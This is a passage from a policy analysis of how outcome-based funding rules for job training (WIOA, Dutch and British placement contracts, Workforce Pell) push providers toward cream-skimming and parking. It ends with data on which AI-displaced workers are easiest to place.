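The local models can be much cruder than the federal one. *Setting Negotiated and Adjusted Levels of Performance* (2026), from Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development, lists the variables Wisconsin uses. For adults and displaced workers, the model's only education variable is whether a person's schooling stopped at a high school diploma, so dropouts and college graduates fall in the same category. Its only age variable is whether a person is between 25 and 44.

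Wisconsin chose the barriers to employment for each target by how well they predicted the outcome. It included none in the target for displaced workers' earnings, and its list of variables does not include previous earnings. A local area could therefore raise its median earnings by enrolling displaced workers who used to be well paid, and its target would rise only as much as their sex, age, race and schooling predicted.

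Providers get even less protection, because the regulation in the eCFR does not require a local board to use a statistical model when it sets their targets. The board may set different measures for its providers after considering its own targets, the services each provider offers and the people each is meant to serve. It decides how much to allow for hard-to-place trainees.

States must also publish results for all the students in each eligible course, not just those on WIOA vouchers, including employment rates, median earnings and credentials. The report includes the number of WIOA participants who face barriers to employment, but the regulation does not require states to adjust the results. A school that admitted only type B students would therefore look far worse than one that admitted only type A. A governor who barred the provider with the worst results when reorganizing a failing area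 would be barring the school whose training had added more jobs.

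## Contracts that pay mostly or only on placement

Under WIOA, a state with poor results risks less than 1 percent of its main federal grant, while a provider paid only for placements can lose everything it spends on a trainee. The Netherlands and Britain have both bought help for unemployed people under similar contracts. Much of that help was job-search support rather than training, but the two cases are good evidence of how providers behave when most of their income depends on placements.

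### What a placement fee pays for

Suppose a funder pays a provider $5,000 for each trainee who finds work and nothing for the others, and a full course costs the provider $1,000 per trainee. In the running example, type A trainees find work 80 percent of the time without training and 84 percent with it, while type B trainees find work 35 percent of the time without training and 50 percent with it.

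| Trainee | Expected fee without the course | Expected fee with the course | Left after paying for the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | $4,000 | $4,200 | $3,200 |
| Type B | $1,750 | $2,500 | $1,500 |

The provider makes more money if it enrolls people of either type and doesn't train them. Training raises its profit only if the fee, multiplied by the increase in the trainee's chance of finding work, exceeds the cost of the course. That requires a fee above $6,667 ($1,000 ÷ 0.15) for type B and above $25,000 for type A. At a fee of $8,000, the provider would train type B, but it would also collect an average of $6,400 for each type A trainee it enrolled and didn't train.

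A fee per placement creates different incentives from a placement-rate target. Type B trainees lower the placement rate, so an agency with a 70 percent target would rather turn them away. They cannot reduce the income from a fee per placement, so a provider with spare places will sign them up and, if the fee is too low to justify the course, park them without giving them the course. The provider will cream-skim instead when places are limited, or when every client brings unavoidable costs such as an interview and a written plan.

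The provider also has to pay its teachers before it knows what it will earn, which is riskier with a small group. With 10 type B trainees, it expects five placements but has about a one-in-six chance of three or fewer, which would cut its income by at least 40 percent. With 100 type B trainees, a shortfall that large would almost never happen. With 10 type A trainees, the chance of one is little more than 1 percent. A provider that can't absorb such a shortfall therefore has another reason to prefer type A.

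### The Dutch move to full payment by result

Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied 243,830 people on unemployment or disability benefits whom the Dutch benefit agency assigned to private providers between 2002 and 2005. At the start, a typical contract paid providers about half as a fixed amount and half on placement. In 2002 a new government announced that it would move to paying entirely by result. The share of clients under contracts paid entirely by result rose from almost none that year to 35 percent in 2003, then dipped before reaching 55 percent in 2005.

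The agency sorted clients into 18 broad types, such as "unemployed, good job prospects", and then assigned them to providers in groups that averaged 29 people. It fixed the payment terms before providers bid. Bidders knew the type of client and the likely size of the group, but not who would be in it. The agency hoped this would let providers specialize while making it harder for them to pick the best individuals.

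The agency used full payment by result mainly for people who were easy to place. It covered 63 percent of unemployed clients with good prospects, and none of those with bad prospects or over 50. Providers placed 43 percent of their clients on full payment and 32 percent on mixed contracts, but most of that gap reflects which clients each type of contract covered. To isolate the effect of the contracts, Koning and Heinrich compared the change in results for types of client that moved to full payment with the change for types that stayed on mixed contracts.

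Koning and Heinrich also measured selection directly, because the agency recorded everyone it assigned, including people who never started. A provider had to draw up a plan for each client and could send back anyone it considered unsuitable. There was no formal limit, but providers knew that sending back many people would hurt their chances of another contract. Koning and Heinrich counted clients whom providers sent back separately from those who didn't start for other reasons, such as having already found a job or not having their plan approved by the agency.

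The table gives the estimated effect of full payment in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | All clients | On unemployment benefits | On disability benefits | Groups of under 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sent the client back | +0.6 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.2) | +1.4 (0.2) | +1.2 (0.4) |
| Client did not start for another reason | +2.3 (1.4) | −0.1 (1.2) | +5.5 (1.9) | +5.1 (2.4) |
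| Client found a job | +2.1 (1.0) | +2.8 (1.1) | +1.2 (1.7) | −0.1 (1.7) |
| Job contract of 6 to 12 months | +2.8 (0.9) | +2.3 (0.9) | +3.3 (0.8) | +1.5 (1.1) |
| Job contract of over 12 months | −0.6 (0.7) | +0.5 (0.4) | −2.1 (1.2) | −1.6 (1.1) |

For people on unemployment benefits, paying only on placement seems to have worked roughly as the government intended. Placements rose by about 3 percentage points with no sign of extra selection, though earlier studies had estimated gains of 5 to 10 points for such groups. Nearly all the extra jobs had contracts of a year or less, and Koning and Heinrich could not tell whether these jobs led to longer ones.

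For people on disability benefits, providers sent back more clients, more clients failed to start, and placements did not reliably rise. Job contracts also shifted from longer to shorter, although the fall in longer contracts could be due to chance. Providers showed the same pattern of selection with small groups, which fits the idea that they select more when they face more risk.

Providers sent back fewer than 3 percent of their clients at the start and just over 1 percent by 2005. The effect on clients who failed to start for other reasons was larger but is harder to interpret. Some had probably found work, but Koning and Heinrich suspect that providers also discouraged some people from taking part, which would appear in the records as the client's own decision.

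Providers that sent back more clients placed fewer of those they kept, so selection did not obviously help them. This relationship disappeared once Koning and Heinrich controlled for differences between providers, probably because badly run providers returned more clients.

### A test for parking

Nobody recorded how much help each client received, so Koning and Heinrich looked for parking indirectly. If providers concentrate on their most employable clients, those clients should find work sooner while the others wait. Koning and Heinrich compared how long clients who found work had spent in the program under each kind of contract, and checked how much of any difference came from higher placement rates.

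Koning and Heinrich found no evidence of parking among clients overall or among those on unemployment benefits. But successful clients on disability benefits spent nearly a fifth less time in the program when providers were paid only on placement, and higher placement rates could not explain the difference. Koning and Heinrich think the most likely reason is that providers parked the hardest cases.

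That is plausible, but placements on short contracts also rose for the same clients, and a provider may be able to find short contracts more quickly than long ones. Clients could therefore have left sooner even if the provider had neglected nobody.

The study also provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Caseworkers had rated most of the clients on disability benefits who came under full payment as having good job prospects. The agency kept mixed contracts for people with mental impairments and nearly all disabled young people without work experience. If full payment led to selection even among the more employable disabled clients, it would probably have led to more among these groups.

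From 2007, the Dutch agency went back to serving clients with good prospects itself and left the harder cases to private providers. Koning and Heinrich note that their results suggest the opposite division, because payment by result had slightly raised placements among clients who were easier to place and had its worst side effects among those who were harder to place.

### Britain's payment groups

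In Britain's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, providers could not send back anyone referred to them. The Department for Work and Pensions referred people who had usually been out of work for nine to twelve months, and assigned them at random to one of the two or three main contractors in each area. The department expected about 80 percent of its payments to depend on outcomes. A contractor earned a fee when a client had worked for a total of three or six months, and a further payment for every four weeks of work after that. Contractors had almost complete freedom to decide what help to give.

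The department knew that contractors on earlier schemes had parked people, so it paid more for clients it expected to be harder to place. It divided them into nine payment groups, mostly according to the benefit they received. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) lists maximum payments of £3,995 for an unemployed person aged 25 or over, £5,900 for a new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance (a benefit for people with an illness or disability), and £13,120 for someone who had moved to that allowance from an older incapacity benefit.

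Higher fees did not make the harder-to-place clients more profitable. The department expected 22 percent of new claimants of the disability benefit to find lasting work, which would have brought a contractor at most about £1,300 per claimant (£5,900 × 0.22). Only 11 percent of those who had completed the program by 2014 found lasting work, which cuts the figure to about £650. Among unemployed people aged 25 or over, 27 percent found lasting work, so each brought in up to about £1,080 on average, despite the lower fee.

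Contractors' spending plans changed in much the same way. In the 20 contracts whose estimates the National Audit Office reviewed, contractors had planned in their bids to spend £1,360 on each new claimant of the disability benefit. They later planned to spend £630, compared with £870 on each person in the largest unemployed group.

Low spending does not prove parking. Some contractors told the auditors that group sessions and less frequent contact suited people who were far from ready for work. The placement rate for the disability group was also about the same as under the previous program, 11 percent against 12. Public Finance's *PAC highlights Work Programme flaws* quotes the chair of Parliament's spending committee saying that almost 90 percent of the group had not moved into jobs. Compared with the earlier rate, that figure shows that the program had not improved on the old one, but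 it does not show why.

The department could not easily check what help people received. It had let the 18 contractors write their own minimum standards, and they produced 212. Only four contractors set different standards for different groups. In a sample of case files, 46 percent of clients had not heard from their contractor in two months, but the sample included people who had already left the program, and the auditors concluded that it was not an effective test of parking.

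The best evidence that parking happened comes from people who worked for the providers. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, quote a subcontractor who described sorting clients by color. Green clients came in once or twice a week and amber clients about once a fortnight, while red ones might get a phone call once a month. The first round of the official evaluation, in 2012, had already concluded that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking". (British writers use "creaming" for giving priority to easy clients who are already enrolled, since nobody could be turned away.)

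The Department for Work and Pensions' later *Work Programme evaluation* (2014) found from interviews and surveys that the payment groups had little effect on whom providers helped. Providers said that people in the same group needed very different amounts of help, and that helping the neediest sometimes cost more than the fee. By 2014 some had shifted their help toward the most job-ready people and toward disability claimants in the group for which the department set a performance target.

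Carter and Whitworth tested the providers' point about variation within groups. They lacked access to the program's records, so they picked 528 people from a national household survey who would have belonged to the four main payment groups, and followed them for about a year. They predicted each person's chance of finding lasting work from characteristics such as health and language. About 37 percent of the tenth of people with the best predicted chances found lasting work, compared with under 2 percent of the tenth with the worst. Nearly all the variation was within payment groups, and payment group alone predicted almost nothing.

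A contractor could therefore expect the same fee for people who had very different chances of earning it that fee. The sample is small and does not include what contractors did, so it shows that they had an incentive to park people but not how much parking occurred.

The program still seems to have helped the people it covered on average. The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020* (2020) compares people who were eligible before the program closed with similar people who would have been eligible afterward. Over two years, those who took part spent 46 more days in work and 70 fewer on out-of-work benefits. But the department's full analysis, *The Work Programme*, covers only people aged 25 or over who had been on unemployment support for a year, so it leaves out most of the people contractors had the strongest reason to park. It also doesn't compare payment by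 result with any other way of paying for the same help, so it cannot show that the contracts themselves produced the gain.

Australia has paid private providers partly by results for longer than Britain has, and it sorts clients using a detailed statistical profile. Carter and Whitworth note that its government has still had to revise the system several times because of parking and gaming, though they do not say how common either was.

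### Passing the risk to subcontractors

The British department made its contracts with large companies, but subcontractors served many of the clients. The 2014 evaluation found that about half the main contractors passed the same incentives and financial risks they faced on to their subcontractors. Around half the subcontractors were small organizations, which are the least able to absorb a run of failed placements. Some main contractors offered easier terms to specialists, often because they needed help with disability claimants.

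JTPA's targets could reach contractors in the same way. Carolyn Heinrich studied an agency in Cook County, Illinois, that passed its incentives on to contractors. She combined a case study with statistical analysis of whom the agency selected and what help they got. Heckman and colleagues, whose edited volume includes the study, report her finding that staff's choices about whom to admit and which service to give them often depended on each other.

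A researcher who measures cream-skimming only at admission will miss an agency that admits hard-to-place people but sends them to its cheapest service. The General Accounting Office similarly alleged in 1991 that the pursuit of awards led JTPA agencies to steer women and minorities into the least productive activities and to deny some of them training altogether. Cook County was a single agency, so it shows how incentives can pass down a chain of contracts but not how often they did.

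### Choosing when to count a trainee

When a reward depends on reaching a target, an agency can also improve its results by choosing when to record people's exits from the program. Suppose an agency needs a 70 percent placement rate by the end of June. So far 90 trainees have left, 66 of whom have jobs, and another 10 have finished their courses without finding work. If the agency records all 10 exits in June, its rate falls to 66 percent and it gets no award. If it waits until July, its June rate stays at 73 percent and it gets the award.

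An agency well above its target can safely record its failures this year, so that they don't count against it next year. An agency with no hope of reaching the target might as well do the same.

Koning and Heinrich describe research by Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (1997, 2004) that found this kind of behavior under JTPA. Agencies tended to postpone the exits of unsuccessful trainees in poor years and to record more of them in good years when they were confident of an award. Changing a date may do no harm in itself, but managing dates takes staff time away from trainees. WIOA's rule that a person exits after 90 days without a service leaves less room for this, although an agency could still postpone an exit by providing one more small service.

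A fee per placement removes most of a provider's reason to move exit dates. If the agency in the example earned $5,000 for each placement, its 66 placements would bring in $330,000 whether it recorded the 10 failures in June or July. Because the Dutch contracts paid this way, Koning and Heinrich think providers had little to gain from manipulating exits, especially where the benefit agency's own records showed when someone had stopped claiming. A provider could still keep a client enrolled longer, hoping the person would find a job unaided and earn it a fee.

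Britain's contracts were mostly of this kind, but the department added a bonus for contractors who exceeded a threshold. Its performance measure was very sensitive to changes in the number of people referred, so the National Audit Office expected all 40 contracts, including the worst performers, to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, at a cost of £31 million. The department estimated that the bonuses would have cost £6 million under an accurate measure.

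Fees per placement can also lead providers to overclaim, because every extra claim brings in money. By March 2014 the British department had paid an estimated £11 million for continued employment that it could not confirm.

### When the funder does the screening

In the US, some funders now pay for training up front and recover the money from trainees who go on to earn enough. Under an *income-share agreement*, the trainee pays a percentage of income for a set period and owes no fixed sum. An *outcomes-based loan* has a fixed balance, but the borrower makes payments only while earning above a set level. *Lessons Learned* (Holzer and Socolow, 2026) reviews 33 of these programs and reports that the threshold is usually $40,000 to $50,000 a year and that repayments average 10 to 15 percent of earnings above it.

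These terms protect trainees if a course fails, but they also give the funder a reason to choose trainees who would earn a lot without the course. Suppose trainees repay 10 percent of their earnings above $40,000. A warehouse worker whose pay rises from $24,000 to $36,000 because of the course repays nothing. A laid-off analyst who earns $60,000 after the course, and would have earned the same without it, repays $2,000 a year. None of the 33 programs based repayments on the increase in a person's earnings.

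Holzer and Socolow warn that program operators and funders may skim in this way. They also note that workers who start on $15,000 to $30,000 are unlikely to reach the usual threshold, so these loans may not suit the courses those workers typically take. Funders who want a market return will probably look for borrowers with better prospects. Governments and charities can accept lower repayments to reach poorer workers, but then they recover less money to train the next group.

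The only formal evaluation so far, which MDRC published in 2025, looked at income-share agreements at four training providers. Most participants said the program helped them get a better job, but only about 40 percent thought it was worth the cost. Of those who owed payments, 37 percent were up to date. Results were better for a small group whose employers made the payments, and substantially better for people with more education.

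Social Finance, the nonprofit whose institute published Holzer and Socolow's review, also sponsored the agreements that MDRC studied, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. But MDRC did not estimate what participants would have earned without the course, and only about a quarter of them answered the follow-up surveys. The better results for educated trainees may reflect what they would have earned anyway, and a funder who used those results to decide whom to lend to would be cream-skimming.

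## The outcome rules now applied to AI-era training

Since July 2026, Americans with low incomes have been able to use a federal Pell Grant, which students generally don't repay, for job courses as short as eight weeks. A laid-off clerk could use this extension, known as Workforce Pell, to train as an IT support technician or a medical assistant, although Congress did not write it specifically for workers displaced by AI. She would need only to qualify for the grant and get into a college, whereas under WIOA she would need a voucher from a training agency.

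A college keeps a student's Pell grant whether or not she finds a job. But a course stays eligible for grants only while its students as a group meet targets for completion, job placement and earnings, and a course that misses them can lose all its Pell money. No outcome data are available yet under the new rules, so the effects on admissions described here are predictions based on the final rule, which the U.S. Department of Education (2026) published in May.

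### How a course qualifies

A course must last at least 8 weeks but less than 15, and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction. An accredited college must have offered it for at least a year. The state's governor then decides whether it prepares people for a high-skill, high-wage or in-demand occupation, and whether it leads to a credential that employers accept and that earns credit toward a longer program. If the governor approves, the Education Department checks the course's length and results.

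Students need a high school diploma or its equivalent, so colleges cannot use the grants for dropouts who have neither. People with a bachelor's degree may enroll, but those with a graduate degree may not. The department expects to help about 187,000 students a year with an average grant of about $1,710.

The first two courses the department approved train emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana, according to *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Courses for truck drivers, welders, phlebotomists and IT support technicians were then awaiting a decision. By late November, the department had approved about three dozen courses in eight states, according to *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant* (Kozlowski, 2026).

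### What each test counts

The placement test changes after three years, and the earnings test doesn't start until 2030. Award years run from July to June.

| Test | Whose results count | What the course must achieve | Award years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Everyone who enrolls | 70% finish within one and a half times the normal length | From 2026–27 |
| Placement in any job | Everyone who leaves the course, including dropouts | 70% have a job in the second quarter after leaving | 2026–27 to 2028–29 |
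| Placement in the occupation | Only people who finish | 70% work in the occupation, or a comparable one, in the second quarter after finishing | From 2029–30 |
| Tuition cap | Pell recipients who finished, have a job and are not studying | Tuition and fees do not exceed "value-added earnings" | From 2030–31 |

The completion and placement tests leave out people who die, become too ill to work, go to prison, or receive orders for more than 30 days of military service. (The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026), a fact sheet, describes the placement test as covering only people who complete the course. For the first three years, the text of the rule also counts dropouts.)

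A course that fails on completion or placement loses its eligibility at the end of the next payment period, with no warning year. The college must then wait two years before it can seek grants for that course or a "substantially similar" one. The college could avoid the wait by relaunching the course for a slightly different occupation, because the wait applies only to courses that prepare people for identical occupations on the official list. One group of commenters gave the example of a truck-driving course relabeled as training for bus drivers.

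A course that fails the earnings test can stay eligible if the college cuts the price to the cap. If the college keeps charging more than the cap and still awards grants, it must repay them.

These penalties apply to the organization that admits the students, whereas WIOA's federal penalty applies to the state. A college therefore has much more reason than a state to care who enrolls in an eight-week course. But it may have less freedom to choose, since public two-year colleges offer about 60 percent of the certificates that take less than a year, and many such colleges admit almost anyone. These colleges could still select students by setting a prerequisite, recruiting at particular employers, or submitting for approval only courses that already attract people with good prospects.

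### Any job counts until mid-2029

The early placement test is easy for people who already have a job. In response to commenters, the department said that a student who holds the same job before and after the course counts as placed. Self-employment also counts.

Hollingsworth describes a bartender who halved her working hours to take an eight-week nursing assistant course at a North Carolina college that is seeking approval. Until mid-2029, a student like her would count as a successful placement even if she went back to full-time bar work and never worked as a nursing assistant. A student who left a course in May would count if he worked in a shop over the Christmas season.

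This test favors people who still have jobs over people who have just lost them. Suppose that 90 percent of employed students would have a job six months after any course, however bad, and that 50 percent of displaced workers would have one after a good course. A college that enrolled 50 of each could then meet the target, even if the course did nothing for the employed half. It would fail with 40 employed students and 60 displaced ones. The employed students need not qualify for a Pell Grant, because the rule does not limit the completion and placement tests to Pell recipients. An employer could therefore help the college meet the target by paying for 50 of its staff to take the course.

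Registered apprentices are the clearest case because they have paid jobs from the start and take classes alongside them. Those classes can qualify for Workforce Pell, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026) explains, and sponsors can split them into several eligible courses. Nearly all the students would count as placed if they stayed with their employers. This may be a good use of the money, since apprentices learn a trade, but the placement rate provides little information about the classes because employers have already chosen whom to hire.

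A college's first application depends on its results from the most recent 12 months of data, before any of its students had a Workforce Pell Grant. Those students often paid for themselves or had an employer who did. If the grants bring in poorer students with weaker work histories, placement rates could fall even though the teaching hasn't changed. A college that expects this may be cautious about whom it recruits with the grants.

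The department accepted the any-job test because states already collect the same figure for WIOA. Most states cannot yet tell from wage records what occupation a person works in, so a stricter test in 2026 would have excluded most courses.

### Placement in the right occupation

From July 2029, a student must work in an occupation the course prepares people for, or in a comparable high-skill, high-wage or in-demand one. The bartender who returned to the bar would then count as a failure. (A state that isn't ready can ask for another year under the old test.)

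This is an improvement because a job in the occupation is better evidence that the course helped, particularly if the occupation requires a license. But it is still an outcome, so a college could pass by enrolling people who already work in the occupation and want another certificate. The department has also suggested that states without occupation data could count a job as comparable if it pays more than a set amount. In such a state, a laid-off analyst might take a welding course, return to analysis at her old salary, and count as placed.

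The occupation test also excludes dropouts from the placement rate, which gives colleges a new way to pass. Suppose that 100 people enroll, all of them could finish, and 60 would get a job in the occupation. If everyone finished, the placement rate would be 60 percent and the course would fail. If 20 of the 40 who would not get such a job dropped out, the completion rate would be 80 percent and the placement rate would rise to 75 percent (60 of 80). The course would then pass both tests without placing any more people. A college can benefit from this without pushing anyone out, by making little effort to keep struggling students, which is a form of parking.

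Until 2029 the college has the opposite incentive, because a dropout without a job lowers both its completion rate and its placement rate.

Students who go straight on to a longer program count as failures under both versions of the placement test unless they also have a job. Many commenters objected, since the law requires the courses to earn credit toward further study. The department replied that the courses are mainly meant to lead to jobs, and that excluding continuing students would encourage colleges to use the courses as feeders for other programs. It also rejected a proposal to count each continuing student as half a person, saying it lacked the authority. The department's worry is reasonable, but the rule gives colleges a reason to avoid applicants who intend to keep studying, some of whom may gain the most in the long run.

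### The same 70 percent for every course

JTPA and WIOA let officials lower the target for an agency or state that enrolled hard-to-place people. But Workforce Pell's 70 percent thresholds apply to every course, regardless of who enrolls or how the local economy is doing.

In the running example, 84 percent of type A applicants and 50 percent of type B applicants find work after training, so a college would need at least 59 type A students in every 100 to keep its grants.

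If a recession or AI cut both groups' chances of finding work by 10 points, to 74 and 40 percent, the college would need 89 type A students in every 100. Under WIOA, the statistical model is supposed to lower the target when the economy weakens. This threshold is fixed, so the college would have to become choosier just when more people need retraining. An assessment company warned the department that the placement threshold might be too high during downturns and as AI affects the job market. The department answered that Congress had set the figure and that it could not create an alternative.

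Luck matters too, especially for small courses. If 20 students leave a course each year and each has a 75 percent chance of having a job, the placement rate will fall below 70 percent about one year in five. The course is more likely than not to fail at least once in three years, even though its expected placement rate is above 70 percent. With type A students, the chance of failing in a given year drops to about 3 percent. A college that runs small courses therefore has good reason to aim well above 70 percent, and enrolling stronger applicants may be the easiest way to do so.

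Several commenters raised this problem. The department replied that participation is voluntary, that small groups are easier to track, and that the placement test matters more for small courses because the tuition cap will not cover the smallest ones. These reasons do not make a rate based on 20 people more reliable.

The thresholds are already keeping courses out. In Michigan, 39 of the 42 courses that sought approval did not yet meet the completion or placement requirement, a state spokesperson told Kozlowski. That could mean that most of the courses were poor, that they enrolled people who are hard to place, or that the colleges lacked the records to show that the courses met the requirements. One state's community colleges told the department that they could not verify past students' jobs because they had never asked most noncredit students for Social Security numbers. The pass rate alone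 does not show which explanation is right, and this is the problem with unadjusted outcomes.

### How the tuition cap works

The law's term "value-added earnings" suggests a measure of what a course added to its graduates' pay. The formula is

value-added earnings = adjusted median earnings − 150% of the poverty line for a single person

The department adjusts the median earnings of the course's working graduates who had a Pell Grant for local prices, then subtracts an amount that is the same for every course. That amount was $22,590 in 2024 and rises with the poverty line. With a deduction of $23,940, the college could charge up to $12,060 if adjusted median earnings were $36,000, and up to $36,060 if they were $60,000.

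The deduction substitutes for the counterfactual, and how well it does so depends on who enrolls. Each row of the table describes a course whose typical graduate is the person named.

| Typical graduate | Yearly earnings without the course | Yearly earnings with it | Actual gain | Value-added earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | $24,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $12,060 |
| Laid-off analyst | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $36,060 |
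| Part-time cleaner | $12,000 | $23,000 | $11,000 | −$940 |

The formula is almost exactly right for the warehouse worker, because without the course he would have earned about as much as the formula deducts. It gives the highest price cap to the analyst's course, which did nothing for her. The cleaner nearly doubled her earnings, but her course would lose its eligibility for grants at any price, because its value-added earnings would be zero or less.

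Many people who now take certificate courses resemble the warehouse worker. The department calculates that the typical financially independent student earned about $22,200 in the year before enrolling, very close to the 2024 deduction, so the formula is a rough but sensible guide for the students these courses have usually served. It works much less well for displaced workers, whose previous pay varies far more. A college could raise its cap by recruiting people with a bachelor's degree who have lost a good job, once their incomes have fallen far enough for them to qualify for a grant.

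Because the cap depends on a median, a single admission can sometimes change it a great deal. If 16 of 31 working graduates earn $60,000 and the other 15 earn $30,000, the median is $60,000 and the cap is $36,060. If one of the 16 had earned $30,000 instead, the cap would be $6,060. Most courses will have a more even spread of earnings, but a college can still raise its cap by getting just over half of its graduates into well-paid jobs, without raising the pay of the rest.

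The median excludes people without jobs, so a graduate who never finds work doesn't lower the cap. The department also excludes anyone studying during the year measured, as many commenters urged. The cap therefore gives programs less reason than the placement test does to turn away applicants who want further education.

### Which colleges the cap would affect

The department will announce the first caps in 2030, using the 2028 earnings of people who finished between July 2026 and June 2027. Until 2030, governors must consider a course's cost and likely wages, but no federal earnings test applies. The department declined to create an interim one. A course with fewer than 30 Pell graduates over four years will have no cap.

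To estimate the effects, the department applied the formula to existing certificate programs.

| Type of college | Typical tuition, programs under one year | Average value-added earnings | Share of programs that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | $3,588 | $19,222 | 84% |
| Private nonprofit | $15,038 | $13,870 | 32% |
| For-profit | $15,148 | $6,286 | 14% |

These figures are probably too high for Workforce Pell because they leave out courses under 300 hours and include programs much longer than 15 weeks. Pass rates also vary widely by field. Nearly all programs in truck driving and related work would pass, compared with about a fifth of those in medical assisting and similar jobs and under 1 percent in cosmetology.

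A public college charging $3,588 would have passed in 2024 if its median graduate earned at least $26,178. Independent students at public colleges already earned about $24,500 before enrolling. The cap therefore gives most public colleges little reason to select for high earnings, unless they want to charge much more.

A for-profit college that charges $15,148, by contrast, would have needed median earnings of $37,738, but graduates of for-profit certificate programs earn about $28,900. To pass, it could cut its price by more than half, teach something that pays better, or enroll students who would have earned another $9,000 anyway. A price cut would clearly benefit students, and the department estimates that about half of for-profit programs could pass by lowering their prices. But where recruiting different students costs a college less than cutting its price, the cap will reward cream-skimming.

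### What officials told the critics

Supporters of strict tests worry mainly about bad courses. A few commenters reminded the U.S. Department of Education that earlier expansions of student aid had attracted expensive, low-quality providers that advertised inflated placement rates. The new rule requires governors to certify placement rates from administrative records such as wage data, so colleges cannot simply report their own. The tuition cap also stops a college from charging $15,000 for a course whose graduates earn barely more than the poverty line. Education Secretary Linda McMahon said in a department announcement that the administration wants to replace expensive programs of little value with cheaper ones that are worth more.

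Pell Grants have a lifetime limit, so a student who uses some of their eligibility on a useless course has less left for a good one. A lower threshold for courses that serve disadvantaged people could leave them with the worst courses. These are strong arguments for a minimum standard, but they don't show that the same standard should apply to every group of students.

Critics repeatedly told the U.S. Department of Education that colleges would respond to the rules by admitting students selectively. One predicted that colleges would turn away the most economically vulnerable applicants and those who seemed likely to drop out. The commenter asked the department to count only full-time jobs that use the skills taught, and to investigate any course whose completion rate rose by more than 15 points in a year. The department declined, saying its measures were rigorous enough and citing audits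 and certification by governors. Certification can catch a college that invents placements, but an auditor would find nothing wrong with the figures of a college that admits only promising students, because those figures are accurate.

Another commenter warned that colleges might narrow their admissions criteria or trim what they teach. The department replied that some choices were "outside the control of the Department, such as having narrow admissions criteria." It thought a drop in quality unlikely, because graduates of weak courses would struggle to find well-paid jobs and this would show up in the tests. That answer does not address admissions. A college that becomes more selective will do better on every test, which could hide a decline in its teaching.

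Several commenters asked for lower thresholds, or some form of risk adjustment, for courses that serve people with criminal records, addictions or no stable housing. The department said it had no authority to add an exception for such courses because Congress had set the 70 percent thresholds without one. In reply to a related request about people on parole, it argued that a course may not be in the interest of someone who would struggle to get a job afterward, and that colleges should advise such applicants accordingly. Advising people not to enroll is right if the course cannot help them, but the department's reasoning also applies to type B applicants, who should enroll because the course would raise their chance of work from 35 to 50 percent, even though they would still struggle to get a job.

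The department had more freedom over what information to collect, and again it mostly chose simplicity. It declined to require separate results for different groups of students, which would have made it possible to recognize courses that serve many people with serious barriers. It also rejected a proposal that colleges report how many of their students had no earlier qualifications, because of the extra paperwork. Without such information, a governor who sees placements rise from 68 to 78 percent cannot tell whether the course improved or began enrolling students who were easier to place.

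The department does have income reports from people who apply for Pell Grants, and it used them to estimate what certificate students earned before they enrolled. The same reports could show whether a course's Pell recipients had higher incomes each year as its results improved. They would not cover students without grants, who also count toward completion and placement.

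## Which AI-displaced workers are easy to place

JTPA's agencies chose among people who were nearly all poor, and about a fifth of those leaving the program in the 1990s had not finished high school. By contrast, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of federal trainees, found that only 3 percent of those from occupations more exposed to AI lacked a high school diploma. About 35 percent had a college degree, and the group had been earning roughly $44,000 a year in 2010 dollars. A provider that wants good results from people like these gains little by avoiding dropouts and more by considering their age, their recent work, where they live and which employers they know.

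### Who is losing work

Employers increasingly give AI as the reason for layoffs. The *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, lists 116,175 job cuts announced from January to August that employers attributed to AI. That was about 22 percent of all announced cuts, more than for any other reason. But these are announcements, and a company may blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are weak.

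Payroll records suggest that people at the start of their careers have been hurt most so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more of them off. The economists warn that they have not established AI as the cause, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

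A 23-year-old who never gets her first office job isn't a displaced worker, because she hasn't lost a job. She has no former wage and hardly any work history, and she may not be poor enough to have priority for a WIOA training voucher. A provider paid for placements takes a bigger risk on her than on a 40-year-old with the same degree who was laid off last month.

Experienced workers also differ a great deal from one another. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines AI exposure with four things that help people recover from losing a job: savings, youth, transferable skills and a dense local job market. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median on these four, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1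 million are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter, mostly clerical and administrative, and 86 percent of these workers are women.

Those scores are assigned to occupations, so a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old one who has spent his career at a small company in a small town. A provider that interviews both will notice the difference, so it could still do a lot of cream-skimming even if a funder paid more for workers from low-scoring occupations.

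### What training did for people from exposed jobs

Hyman and colleagues started with more than 1.6 million spells of training under WIA and WIOA between 2012 and 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure with an existing score of how well machine learning suits its tasks. Seven people had rated each work activity by answering 23 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and the score gives more weight to the activities that matter most in the job. They called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median. The most common jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk in the most exposed fifth, and laborer, forklift driver and packer in the least exposed fifth.

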